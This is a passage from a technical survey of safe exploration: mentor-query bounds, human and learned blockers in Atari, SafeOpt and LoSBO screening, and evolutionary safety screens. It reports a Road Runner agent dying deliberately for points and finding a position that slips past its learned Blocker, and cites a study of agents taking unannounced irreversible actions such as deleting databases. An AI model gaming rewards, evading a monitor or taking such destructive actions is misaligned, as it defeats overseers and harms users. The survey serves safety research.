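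*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the agent cautious when it acts alone as well. The agent collects the most probable explanations of its world until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. If the designers set the pessimism high enough, the agent will very probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers must choose a broad class of events in advance, but they need not specify the ones they fear. The calculation is intractable in general. Pessimism also serves "to discourage novelty", which is the opposite of what novelty search aims to do.

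How often does an agent have to ask? Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, answer this for a simpler setting. In each round t, the agent sees an input xₜ and either picks an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, if none has happened so far. The probability of getting through all T rounds is therefore the product

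μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Most learning theory adds payoffs, so good rounds can make up for bad ones. Multiplying payoffs rules this out, and a single payoff of zero makes the whole product zero. The agent's "regret" is the mentor's product minus its own. A regret near 0 means the agent is almost as safe as the mentor. A regret near 1 means the mentor would almost certainly have avoided a catastrophe and the agent almost certainly causes one.

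The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It has only the mentor's answers and the assumption, called local generalization, that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input.

In general, though, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls towards zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

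### Why a few questions are not enough

Suppose a chemical plant has to either heat or cool each of a million batches. The right choice depends on the batch's composition, a number between 0 and 1 that falls into one of 10,000 narrow bands. Within each band one choice is always safe, but knowing the safe choice in one band doesn't help predict it in another. The wrong choice's chance of causing an explosion rises from zero at the edges of a band to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, and averages 1 in 40,000.

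An engineer knows the right choice for every band and would cause no explosions, but the control program queries the engineer only 1,000 times, so it learns the right choice for at most a tenth of the bands. In the rest it has to guess, and it gets about 450,000 batches wrong. The expected number of explosions is about 11, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The program could have prevented every explosion by asking once in each band, which takes 10,000 questions, or 1% of the batches. But it does not know how narrow the bands are. Plaut and colleagues show that whenever the rate of questions falls towards zero, some way of dividing the inputs makes disaster nearly certain in a long enough run. The bands are so narrow that the agent never asks in most of them, but still wide enough for its wrong guesses to add up.

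The example is hopeless because the engineer's choices follow no pattern. If the engineer heated everything above a certain composition, a modest number of answers would show roughly where the threshold lies. Plaut and colleagues prove that when the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, both the regret and the rate of questions can fall to zero. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite "VC dimension" and the inputs are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the policies in the class can assign actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for threshold rules, and in the plant it grows with the number of bands.

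Their algorithm keeps a weight for each possible policy and reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. It occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, which limits the number of mistakes. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks before taking an action if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended that action. The designers still have to know a suitable class of policies before the first round.

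### When actions have lasting effects

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, in a world where some actions cannot be undone. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but follows a separate path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent falls behind in every later round. The agent would still count as asymptotically optimal, because it is doing as well as anyone can in Hell.

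The proof starts from a standard learning algorithm that receives the right answer in every round. The first step converts it into one that receives the answer only on request. The second adds a rule to request help in unfamiliar states, which keeps the total risk low. The third shows that any agent with this safety guarantee also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor. As runs get longer, the average shortfall per round and the rate of requests both approach zero, without any resets.

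The number of questions is still large, growing roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, a million rounds would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and the 2025 paper calls obtaining one a major open problem.

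More recent work confirms the need for help or resets. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compares robot-learning methods as their surroundings become less reversible. Every method without resets, including those designed for safety, got stuck in irreversible traps more and more often, while methods with resets kept learning. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that assigns negative rewards to novelty and asks one or more mentors for help less and less often. A mentor only has to know a safe action and doesn't need to recognise every catastrophic one.

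### A human who blocks actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human supervision of agents learning three Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate these decisions, and it replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

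Nothing in these games is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each:

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

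Agents that received penalties but no blocking after the human phase never fully stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned, and its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30% as training continued. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

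In Road Runner, an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. This position was unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20. They could fix the Blocker after it failed only because a death in Road Runner does no real harm.

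Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. With an agent that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, they estimate at least a year.

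A search that produces programs has the same difficulty. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of FunSearch's million or so iterations would need about eight years of full-time work. The games were also easier to supervise because the person could always avert the catastrophe at the last moment. Nobody can do that with an explosive, so the mentor has to judge the candidate before the test starts.

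Letting the system decide when to call someone can save time. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a robot to do this from records of past interventions, because too many requests overload the operator and late ones can lead to irreparable failures. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by letting a second learning agent decide when to step in and what to do, with human takeover only as a backstop.

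Such systems must recognise danger in time, and current AI agents often show no sign of doing so. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents took 97% of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk, and 75% of those actions were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. An outside check on permissions is therefore safer than relying on the agent to ask first.

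### When nobody can judge the candidate

All these methods assume a competent mentor, but nobody has experience with a truly novel candidate. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may never take some dangerous series of actions because it is too complex and unfamiliar, and may still fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. An ethics committee reviewed the TGN1412 trial, but the volunteers still received the drug ten minutes apart.

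Mentee and the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* partly avoid this problem because their mentors demonstrate safe actions instead of vetting strange ones. Such demonstrations suit a robot that must act at every moment. They are less useful to an open-ended search, which can always retest a safe seed but learns almost nothing new by doing so.

A better reply is that the mentor can often judge the test without understanding the candidate. A chemist who cannot tell whether a new compound will explode can still calculate the most energy one milligram could release and choose a shield that would withstand it. A system administrator who cannot follow a program's code can still know which folders it can change. These judgements apply even to candidates nobody has imagined yet, and the search can obtain them without causing an accident.

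This reply fails for mirror bacteria because they could multiply beyond any limit on quantity and no biologist has handled them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

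## Testing only candidates proven safe

A search can manage without a mentor if its designers know at least one safe candidate and how quickly safety changes between similar candidates. They can then work out the worst result a new candidate could have before testing it. If that result is acceptable, the search may run the test.

### The Lipschitz condition

Suppose a brittle robot arm moves above a table, and a candidate is the position of one dial on its controller. The safety function f(x) is the lowest height, in centimetres, to which setting x steers the tip. The threshold h is 0, because a negative value means that the controller drives the tip into the table. The Lipschitz condition limits how steeply f can rise or fall:

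|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between two settings, and L is the largest possible change in f per unit of distance. If f(x) is at least ℓ(x) at a setting known to be safe, then f(x′) cannot be lower than ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′). So the screen clears x′ for testing if

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose the lower bound at the safe setting is 2 centimetres and L is 4. The screen clears every setting within 0.5 of the safe one, because 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. A setting 0.4 away would, at worst, bring the tip down to 0.4 centimetres.

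Each safe test can extend the cleared range. If the tip stays at least 3 centimetres up at the setting 0.4 away from the start, that setting clears everything within 0.75 of itself, and the search can go as far as 1.15 from the start. If the tip stays only 0.4 centimetres up, the setting clears everything within 0.1 of itself, which the original range already covers.

The screen can allow a dangerous test if L is set too low. If the true L is 8, a setting 0.4 away can have the value 2 − 8 × 0.4 = −1.2, and the arm breaks in a test that the screen allowed. Setting L too high is safe but slows the search. Raising L from 4 to 8 shrinks the cleared range from 0.5 to 0.25 on each side, and with three dials, the same halving on each dial shrinks the cleared volume to an eighth.

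L is hard to measure because the slope between two tested settings gives only a lower bound on L, and f may be steeper somewhere in between. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out that the tests used to estimate L must also be safe. A later summary of their work for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. This can be easy for a simple arm. When the base joint of a 60-centimetre arm turns by one degree, the tip moves at most about 1.05 centimetres. But geometry alone gives no such limit for a controller that reacts to its own sensors.

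### Gaussian processes

A real search also has to deal with measurement errors, and it should combine the results of all its tests. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that gives each untested candidate x a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures the prediction's uncertainty.

The user first chooses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that states how closely the values of two candidates should be related. Most kernels contain a length scale, which determines how quickly this relationship fades with distance. If the model predicts zero everywhere before the first test, its predictions afterwards are

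μ(x) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

The vector y contains the test results, s² is the variance of the measurement error, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix K contains the kernel values between the tested candidates, and the vector k contains the kernel values between x and each tested candidate.

With a single error-free test and a starting variance of 1, the formulas reduce to μ = ρy and σ = √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the tested and the untested candidate. Suppose the test gave y = 2. For a close neighbour with ρ = 0.9, the prediction is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so two standard deviations below the prediction is 0.93, which is above a threshold of zero. For a more distant candidate with ρ = 0.5, the same calculation gives −0.73, which is below the threshold, so the model does not rule out harm.

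This calculation assumes the correlations are correct. If the user picks too long a length scale, the model overestimates the correlation between distant candidates, and its predictions about them are overconfident.

### How SafeOpt chooses a test

Bayesian optimization is a family of search methods that use a surrogate model of this kind to pick the next test. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, combined it with Lipschitz screening in an algorithm called SafeOpt. The algorithm starts from a finite list of candidates, at least one safe seed, a threshold h and a known L. In the basic version, f is both the score and the safety function. Each round has six steps:

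1. **Confidence intervals.** For each candidate, compute the interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β sets how cautious the search is. Keep only the part that overlaps with the candidate's earlier intervals, so that no interval ever grows. Call its ends ℓ(x) and u(x).
2. **Safe set.** Clear every candidate x′ for which some candidate x in the previous safe set satisfies ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. **Maximizers.** Within the safe set, find the candidates that could still be the best. These are the ones whose upper end u(x) is at least as high as the highest lower end in the set.
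4. **Expanders.** Within the safe set, find the candidates whose test might clear new ones. A candidate x qualifies if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set.
5. **Choice.** Among the maximizers and expanders, pick the candidate with the widest interval.
6. **Test.** Run the test, add the result to the model and start again.

In the following example, the threshold is 0, L is 4, and the search has already established that A and B are safe:

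| Candidate | Position | Interval | In the safe set? | Maximizer? | Expander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.8 to 2.2 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 0.25 | 2.3 to 2.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 0.5 | 1.4 to 3.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.75 | 0.4 to 4.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E | 1 | −1.5 to 5.0 | No | – | – |

B has a lower bound of 2.3, so every candidate within 0.575 of it is proven safe, which includes C and D but not E. A cannot be the best candidate, because its upper bound of 2.2 is below B's lower bound. SafeOpt tests D, which has the widest interval in the safe set. If the result narrows D's interval to between 1.1 and 1.5, the search can test E in a later round, because E's value must be at least 1.1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

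An ordinary Bayesian search that picks the candidate with the highest upper end would have tested E immediately. E may be the best candidate, but it may also break the arm.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tests only candidates whose true value is at least h and, after a finite number of tests, identifies a candidate whose value is within ε of the best it could have reached safely. The user chooses δ and ε.

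The probability covers the entire run, however many tests it contains. With δ = 0.01, at most one run in a hundred should include any unsafe test. That rate may be acceptable in a laboratory that can replace its robots, but it is far too high when the possible loss has no limit.

The proof requires a correct L, a limit on the measurement errors and a β large enough to keep the true function inside all the intervals. How large β must be depends on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that fit the chosen kernel. This norm is a single number that grows as the function becomes larger or more wiggly relative to the kernel, and the user must know an upper bound on it before the first test. In Ord and colleagues' terms for safety arguments, δ is only the probability of harm given that the argument is sound.

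The theorem can also require many tests. Its limit on the number of tests depends on the number of candidates the search can safely reach divided by ε², so doubling the precision quadruples this ratio.

### Versions without L, and with several constraints

Many users of SafeOpt leave out the Lipschitz constant L. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) treat L as another setting to tune, and instead clear a candidate whenever its own lower confidence bound, μ − βσ, is above the threshold. To find expanders, they suppose that a test of x has given the most favourable result, u(x), and check whether any new candidate would then pass. Sui and colleagues had already mentioned the option of leaving out L in the original SafeOpt paper. This avoids the difficult choice of L, but safety then depends entirely on the kernel and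 β, and the kernel's length scale largely replaces L as the assumption about how quickly the function can change.

Other versions measure safety separately from the score, which is necessary when dangerous candidates can score well. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety functions, each with its own model. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) does the same with an algorithm called StageOpt, which clears a candidate only if it passes the screen for every constraint. StageOpt first runs only tests that might enlarge the safe set, then looks for the best candidate inside it. This is convenient when safety and quality require different measurements. In the first stage, for example, a doctor could ask a patient only whether a treatment is comfortable, and measure its benefit later.

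### Stimulating the spinal cord

The original SafeOpt paper includes an application to spinal cord injuries. Sui and colleagues used recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of injured rats, covering 126 electrode configurations, so the algorithms' choices could not harm the animals. SafeOpt very rarely chose a configuration whose muscle response fell below the threshold, while an ordinary Bayesian search did so quickly.

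The StageOpt team then ran an experiment with a tetraplegic patient to find stimulation patterns that would help the patient grip. Bad patterns can be painful. The implant had 32 channels, and the experiment took 564 trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns using comparisons between trials instead of numerical scores. For each pattern, the researchers tried every combination of frequency and strength within a narrow range.

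Sui and colleagues report that StageOpt never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice.

This is good evidence that the method can be useful in practice, but it comes from one patient. The trials were not independent, because the algorithm built each pattern on earlier safe ones. If they had been, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of unsafe patterns at about 0.5%. The method also assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same, which is doubtful over ten weeks of rehabilitation.

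### Tuning a quadrotor and a race car

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a small commercial quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Each candidate was a pair of numbers that set how strongly the drone reacted to its position and speed. They divided the range from −0.6 to 0.1 into steps, which gave 10,000 pairs, and deliberately included positive values that were certain to cause a crash.

In each test, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and a motion-capture system recorded its flight for five seconds. The score combined flight errors and steering effort, and a score below the threshold counted as unsafe. This measures danger indirectly, because an unstable drone usually flies badly, but it would not detect a drone that hit a person while following its path accurately.

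The search began with the pair (−0.4, −0.4), which made the drone fly poorly but stably. It used the version without L and set β to 2. After 30 flights it had mapped the safe region and found a fast, smooth controller, and no tested pair had fallen below the threshold. An ordinary Bayesian search would have begun with (0.1, 0.1), where the predictions were most uncertain, and that pair makes the drone unstable. Thirty safe flights are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

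*Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) describes a more recent experiment in which a related method, COAT-MPC, tuned the controller of a model race car. COAT-MPC found the best settings in 20 to 25 tests and violated the constraint less often than SafeOpt and two other methods, but it still did so once. The paper suggests that outside disturbances, such as errors in the car's estimate of its own movement, may have caused the violation. That is plausible, but a car on a real track will always have such errors, so a guarantee that leaves them out does not cover the actual test.

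*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) lists further uses of SafeOpt and its variants on drive systems, pendulums and walking robots. It also mentions work by Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) in which badly chosen Gaussian process settings led to safety violations. Laboratories may be less likely to publish a search that wrecked their robot, so published results could look better than results overall.

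### Why common implementations lose the guarantee

Nearly all these experiments depart from the theorem in the same way. In the 2015 proof, the confidence interval extends √β standard deviations to each side of the prediction, with

β = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ)

where B is an upper bound on the square of the RKHS norm, t is the number of the current test, and γ measures how much t tests can reveal about the function. With B = 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.01, the interval would extend about 703 standard deviations each way. Hardly any untested candidate could pass such a screen.

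Programmers therefore replace the formula with a fixed number of standard deviations, typically two, three or four. Fiedler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used such a shortcut, and that this voids the guarantee. Later formulas give much narrower intervals, but they still add the function's norm to β. A function with norm 10 therefore needs a β above 10, more than five times the popular value of 2.

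To see whether this matters in practice, they ran each method 10,000 times on each of 100 randomly generated functions with norm 10, with 20 tests per run. "Final performance" in the table is the search's progress from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's highest value (100%).

| Method | Runs with an unsafe test, average | Runs with an unsafe test, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
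|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Sound formula, norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Sound formula, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Sound formula, norm wrongly set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

On the worst function, more than a quarter of the runs included an unsafe test. A laboratory has only one function and cannot know whether it is the worst one, so it cannot rely on the average of about 4%.

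The sound formula, which Fiedler and colleagues call Real-β-SafeOpt, prevented all unsafe tests when it had the correct norm, but almost a third of those runs never got started. The user also has to know the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing it and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. An overestimate is safe but can stop the search altogether, while an underestimate allows unsafe tests again.

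### A guarantee that needs only L and the size of the errors

Their remedy is the last method in the table, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It keeps the Gaussian process for choosing informative tests but no longer uses it to judge safety. If y is the result of testing x, and no measurement error can exceed E, LoSBO clears x′ when

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The true value f(x) cannot be lower than y − E, and f(x′) cannot be lower than f(x) − L · d(x, x′). So if the inequality holds, f(x′) is at least h. For the robot arm, a measured height of 2.2 cm and a maximum error of 0.2 cm give the lower bound of 2 cm used in the first example.

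This guarantee has no failure probability δ. If L and E are correct and the seeds are safe, LoSBO never tests an unsafe candidate, whatever kernel or β the user picks. A poor choice of β can only slow the search, so the user can adjust it during the run.

The zeros in the table therefore follow from the set-up. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the hidden functions and added 10%, and they drew the measurement errors from a range with a known limit. A real laboratory cannot calculate L this way and does not know the limit on its errors. The experiment does show that, with this knowledge of L and the errors, LoSBO makes more progress than the other methods, although nobody has proved that it will always explore well.

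It also showed that false alarms are a problem in practice. A candidate whose true value is just above the threshold can produce a measurement below it, and an operator who sees that reading may stop the machine. Fiedler and colleagues avoided this by setting E to twice the largest possible error, which made the safe set smaller.

### How other researchers have responded

Stenger and colleagues, some of whom also worked on LoSBO, report in their 2026 review that most practical applications still set β to a constant. They accept that this often invalidates the guarantee but think it may still produce usefully "cautious" behaviour. Fiedler and colleagues agree that a fixed β can be a useful rule of thumb, but say that a search relying on one no longer meets a strict safety requirement. For robots that can survive a few crashes, they recommend replacing SafeOpt with methods designed to learn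 from crashes. A laboratory that has found a good β by trial and error should count those trials against its safety budget.

Finding L is still a weak point. Stenger and colleagues call it "not trivial" and suggest a simulation or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the outcome responds to small changes. They also cite a study that used the Lipschitz method to tune a car's steering.

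Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, also prefer L to the RKHS norm, because L is easier for engineers to interpret. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby test results, which takes much less computing time when there are many tests. They compared it with SafeOpt on a seven-jointed robot arm that had to reach a point without hitting an obstacle. In simulation, with L set to 1.75, CoLSafe expanded its safe set considerably faster than SafeOpt and had finished by the 60th test.

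Most safe Bayesian optimization methods assume that very large measurement errors are extremely rare and that errors have the same spread for every candidate. Radar sensors, for example, can break the first assumption. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) draw many random errors from a model of the sensor and use the largest as a limit that very probably holds. They have tested the method only in simulation, and it still requires a known RKHS norm.

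### Safe regions that the search cannot reach

Even when L is exactly right, a Lipschitz screen can miss most of the safe candidates, because it expands the safe set outwards from the seed in steps, and each step has to start from a candidate already in the set.

Suppose the dial on the robot arm is safe from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, but unsafe in between. A search that starts at 0.5 will never reach the second region, however high the arm is in the first. For any setting a in the first region and any setting b in the second, there is an unsafe setting z between them. Since f(z) is below 0, f(a) is less than L times the distance from a to z. Because b is farther from a than z is, f(a) − L · d(a, b) is negative and the screen rejects b.

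With two or more dials, the search may find a safe way round the unsafe region. If there isn't one, it needs a second safe seed on the far side. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only the best candidate that the search can reach from its seeds. Some later methods aim to explore separate safe regions. One approach that Fiedler and colleagues mention adds a backup controller, so safety no longer depends on the screen alone.

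Measurement errors shrink the reachable region further. If the search can determine each value only to within ε, it must subtract ε from the value at every step, so a narrow strip of barely safe candidates can stop it just as an unsafe gap would.

SafeOpt is also limited in how many parameters it can tune, because it has to check a finite list of candidates. The quadrotor's 10,000 pairs correspond to 100 values for each of two parameters. With six parameters at 100 values each, the list would contain a trillion candidates. Fiedler and colleagues consider such lists impractical beyond about three parameters. They offer a variant of LoSBO that searches continuous ranges and can handle moderately more parameters.

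### Programs and molecules

All these methods need a measure of distance between candidates that helps predict whether they are safe. The difference in settings is a reasonable choice for a controller with two dials, but programs have no equally obvious measure.

The distance between two programs could be measured by counting the characters that differ. Suppose harmless programs have a safety value of 1, destructive ones have −1, and the threshold is 0. Two programs one character apart can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, like the commands that delete a folder and the whole disk, so the Lipschitz constant L has to be at least 2. Knowing that one program is safe then proves the safety only of programs at most half a character away, and the only such program is the original. The screen would be perfectly safe, but only because it would never allow a new test.

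A similar problem arises with molecules. Methanol and ethanol differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but people drink ethanol, while a small amount of methanol can blind or kill. A chemist could choose a distance measure that puts the two far apart, but only because they already know that methanol is much more poisonous.

Researchers can sometimes learn a distance from earlier data. In another experiment, Sui and colleagues used SafeOpt to recommend films without suggesting any the viewer would dislike. Films have no natural distance either, so the researchers described each one by 20 numbers calculated from other viewers' ratings. This worked well because those ratings measured what they wanted to predict. A bad recommendation would also waste only an evening. For poisons, the equivalent would be a large collection of toxicity measurements on related molecules. But a new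 molecule may be poisonous in a way that none of the earlier ones were, and numbers derived from those measurements could place it next to a harmless one.

A laboratory can still use Lipschitz screening for the parts of a test that are ordinary quantities, such as the temperature for a fixed molecule or the memory limit for a fixed program. That makes one candidate safer to study, but it doesn't establish which new molecule or program an open-ended search can safely test next.

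## Predicting unsafe candidates in evolutionary and novelty-seeking search

Nobody has a distance measure that would prove a new program or molecule safe. A search can still screen out candidates that resemble known harmful ones, because similar candidates are often harmful too. This screening needs less prior knowledge than SafeOpt and fits into ordinary evolutionary algorithms, but its accuracy is not guaranteed.

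### Judging a candidate by its nearest neighbour

In 2009, Hirotaka Kaji, Kokolo Ikeda and Hajime Kita proposed violation avoidance, a simple screen for evolutionary searches that run on real equipment such as diesel engines. Whenever the algorithm produces a new candidate, the screen finds the most similar candidate already tested. If that neighbour was safe, the algorithm tests the new candidate; otherwise, it discards the new candidate and generates another.

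In the earlier search, testing any number above 5 does harm. The search has safely tested 4.2 and 4.8 and now proposes 5.5. The screen lets 5.5 through because the nearest tested number, 4.8, was safe.

Like most penalties, violation avoidance cannot prevent the first harmful test, because until then every neighbour is safe. A laboratory can reduce the problem by entering known harmful examples, perhaps from accidents elsewhere, before the search begins.

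The screen becomes useful after the accident, when the dividing line lies halfway between 4.8 and 5.5, at 5.15. It correctly rejects 5.3 but misses 5.1, which does harm. Recording 5.1 as unsafe moves the line to 4.95, and the screen then rejects 4.97, a false alarm because that candidate would have been harmless.

The user can shift the line with weights. Uchida and colleagues give the formula as

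distance(new, old) = ‖new − old‖ / w(old)

where w has one value for safe old candidates and another for unsafe ones. A lower weight makes an old candidate count as farther away. With a weight of 0.5 for safe candidates and 1 for unsafe ones, the line after the first accident would have been at about 5.03 instead of 5.15, and the screen would have caught 5.1.

### Six algorithms on two functions

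Kim and colleagues compared violation avoidance with five other algorithms. One was the same evolutionary algorithm without a screen. The other four used Gaussian processes: SafeOpt, the modified version that does not use the Lipschitz constant L, and a variant of each, called Safe-UCB and modified Safe-UCB. These variants always test the cleared candidate with the highest upper confidence bound. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were given a value of L calculated from the true function, a calculation no real laboratory could do.

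Each candidate was a pair of numbers between −5 and 5. A run consisted of 100 tests and began with either 2 or 10 safe seeds, and the researchers made 20 runs for each setting. The first function, called Sphere, is a single smooth hill:

f(x) = −(x₁² + x₂²)

They set the safety threshold at the 95th percentile of the function's values, so only the 5% of candidates within about 1.26 of the top were safe.

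The second function, Styblinski–Tang, has four hills:

f(x) = −½ · Σ (xᵢ⁴ − 16xᵢ² + 5xᵢ)

The highest hill, near (−2.9, −2.9), rises to about 78. Two others reach 64, and the lowest, diagonally opposite the highest, reaches 50. With the threshold at the 65th percentile, safe ground connects the three higher hills but not the lowest. At the 75th percentile, unsafe ground separates all four.

On the Sphere function, the algorithm made about as many unsafe tests with violation avoidance as with no screen, or slightly fewer. Kim and colleagues suggest that a candidate's nearest neighbour is a poor guide to its safety when unsafe tests are fairly rare. This fits how the screen works, since it can reject only candidates close to one already recorded as unsafe.

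Most of the Gaussian process methods ran fewer unsafe tests with 10 safe seeds than with 2, because they could fit a better model. The two evolutionary algorithms ran more, because their population was as large as the number of seeds and a larger population explored more widely.

When all the seeds lay on the lowest of the four hills, no method ever left it, at either threshold. When the seeds were split evenly between the two middle hills, violation avoidance could reach the highest hill even at the stricter threshold, where unsafe ground surrounds that hill, but it tested unsafe candidates along the way.

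Crossover probably helped. If one parent is at (−2.9, 2.7) and the other at (2.7, −2.9), a child that takes its first coordinate from the first parent and its second coordinate from the other lands at (−2.9, −2.9), on top of the highest hill, without the search testing any points in between. This works because the hills form a regular grid. On a less regular function, the same jump could easily land on an unsafe point.

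SafeOpt and Safe-UCB stayed safe here by rejecting almost every candidate, so they hardly improved on their seeds. The function is steepest at the edges of the square, where it changes by around 170 per unit along one axis, and L must be at least as large as the steepest slope. With L = 170, the methods can accept a candidate 0.1 away from a seed only if the seed's value is at least 17 above the threshold.

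The results so far come from runs with no limit on unsafe tests. The ranking changed when the safety budget was zero, so that a run ended at its first unsafe test. On the Sphere function, the modified methods had scored better than the originals without a limit, but with a budget of zero only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB converged efficiently on the top. On the four hills, violation avoidance dropped from among the best to extremely poor, and the two modified methods performed best.

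Violation avoidance could not have helped here, because its screen had no harmful examples to work with until the accident that ended the run. Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms could become safe optimizers with the help of such screens. That seems fair for a laboratory with a few spare robots, but a laboratory that cannot tolerate a single accident gains nothing from violation avoidance unless it can supply harmful examples in advance.

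### Estimating the Lipschitz constant during the search

The safe CMA-ES of Uchida and colleagues tries to keep the advantages of Lipschitz screening without asking the user for L. Ordinary CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, draws each generation of candidates from a bell-shaped cloud, then moves and reshapes the cloud towards the candidates that scored best. The safe version adds four steps to each generation:

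1. Fit a Gaussian process to the safety results of the last five generations.
2. Find the steepest slope in the model's predictions and use it as the estimate of L. Increase the estimate if there are few results to learn from.
3. Around each recent safe candidate x, mark out a ball of radius (s(x) − h)/L, where s(x) is its measured safety value and h the threshold. Together, the balls form the estimated safe region.
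4. If a new candidate lies outside this region, move it in a straight line towards a safe candidate until it reaches the edge of that candidate's ball, and test it there.

Violation avoidance would discard such a candidate, whereas safe CMA-ES moves it closer to the safe setting and then tests it. In the robot-arm example, the ball around the safe setting has a radius of 0.5, so the algorithm would move a candidate at a distance of 0.8 to a distance of 0.5. That test can still do harm if the estimate of L is too low.

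If half the tests in a generation were unsafe, the algorithm then multiplies its estimate by about 3.2, which shrinks the radius in the example to 0.16. This correction helps the next generation, but like a penalty, it comes after the harm is done.

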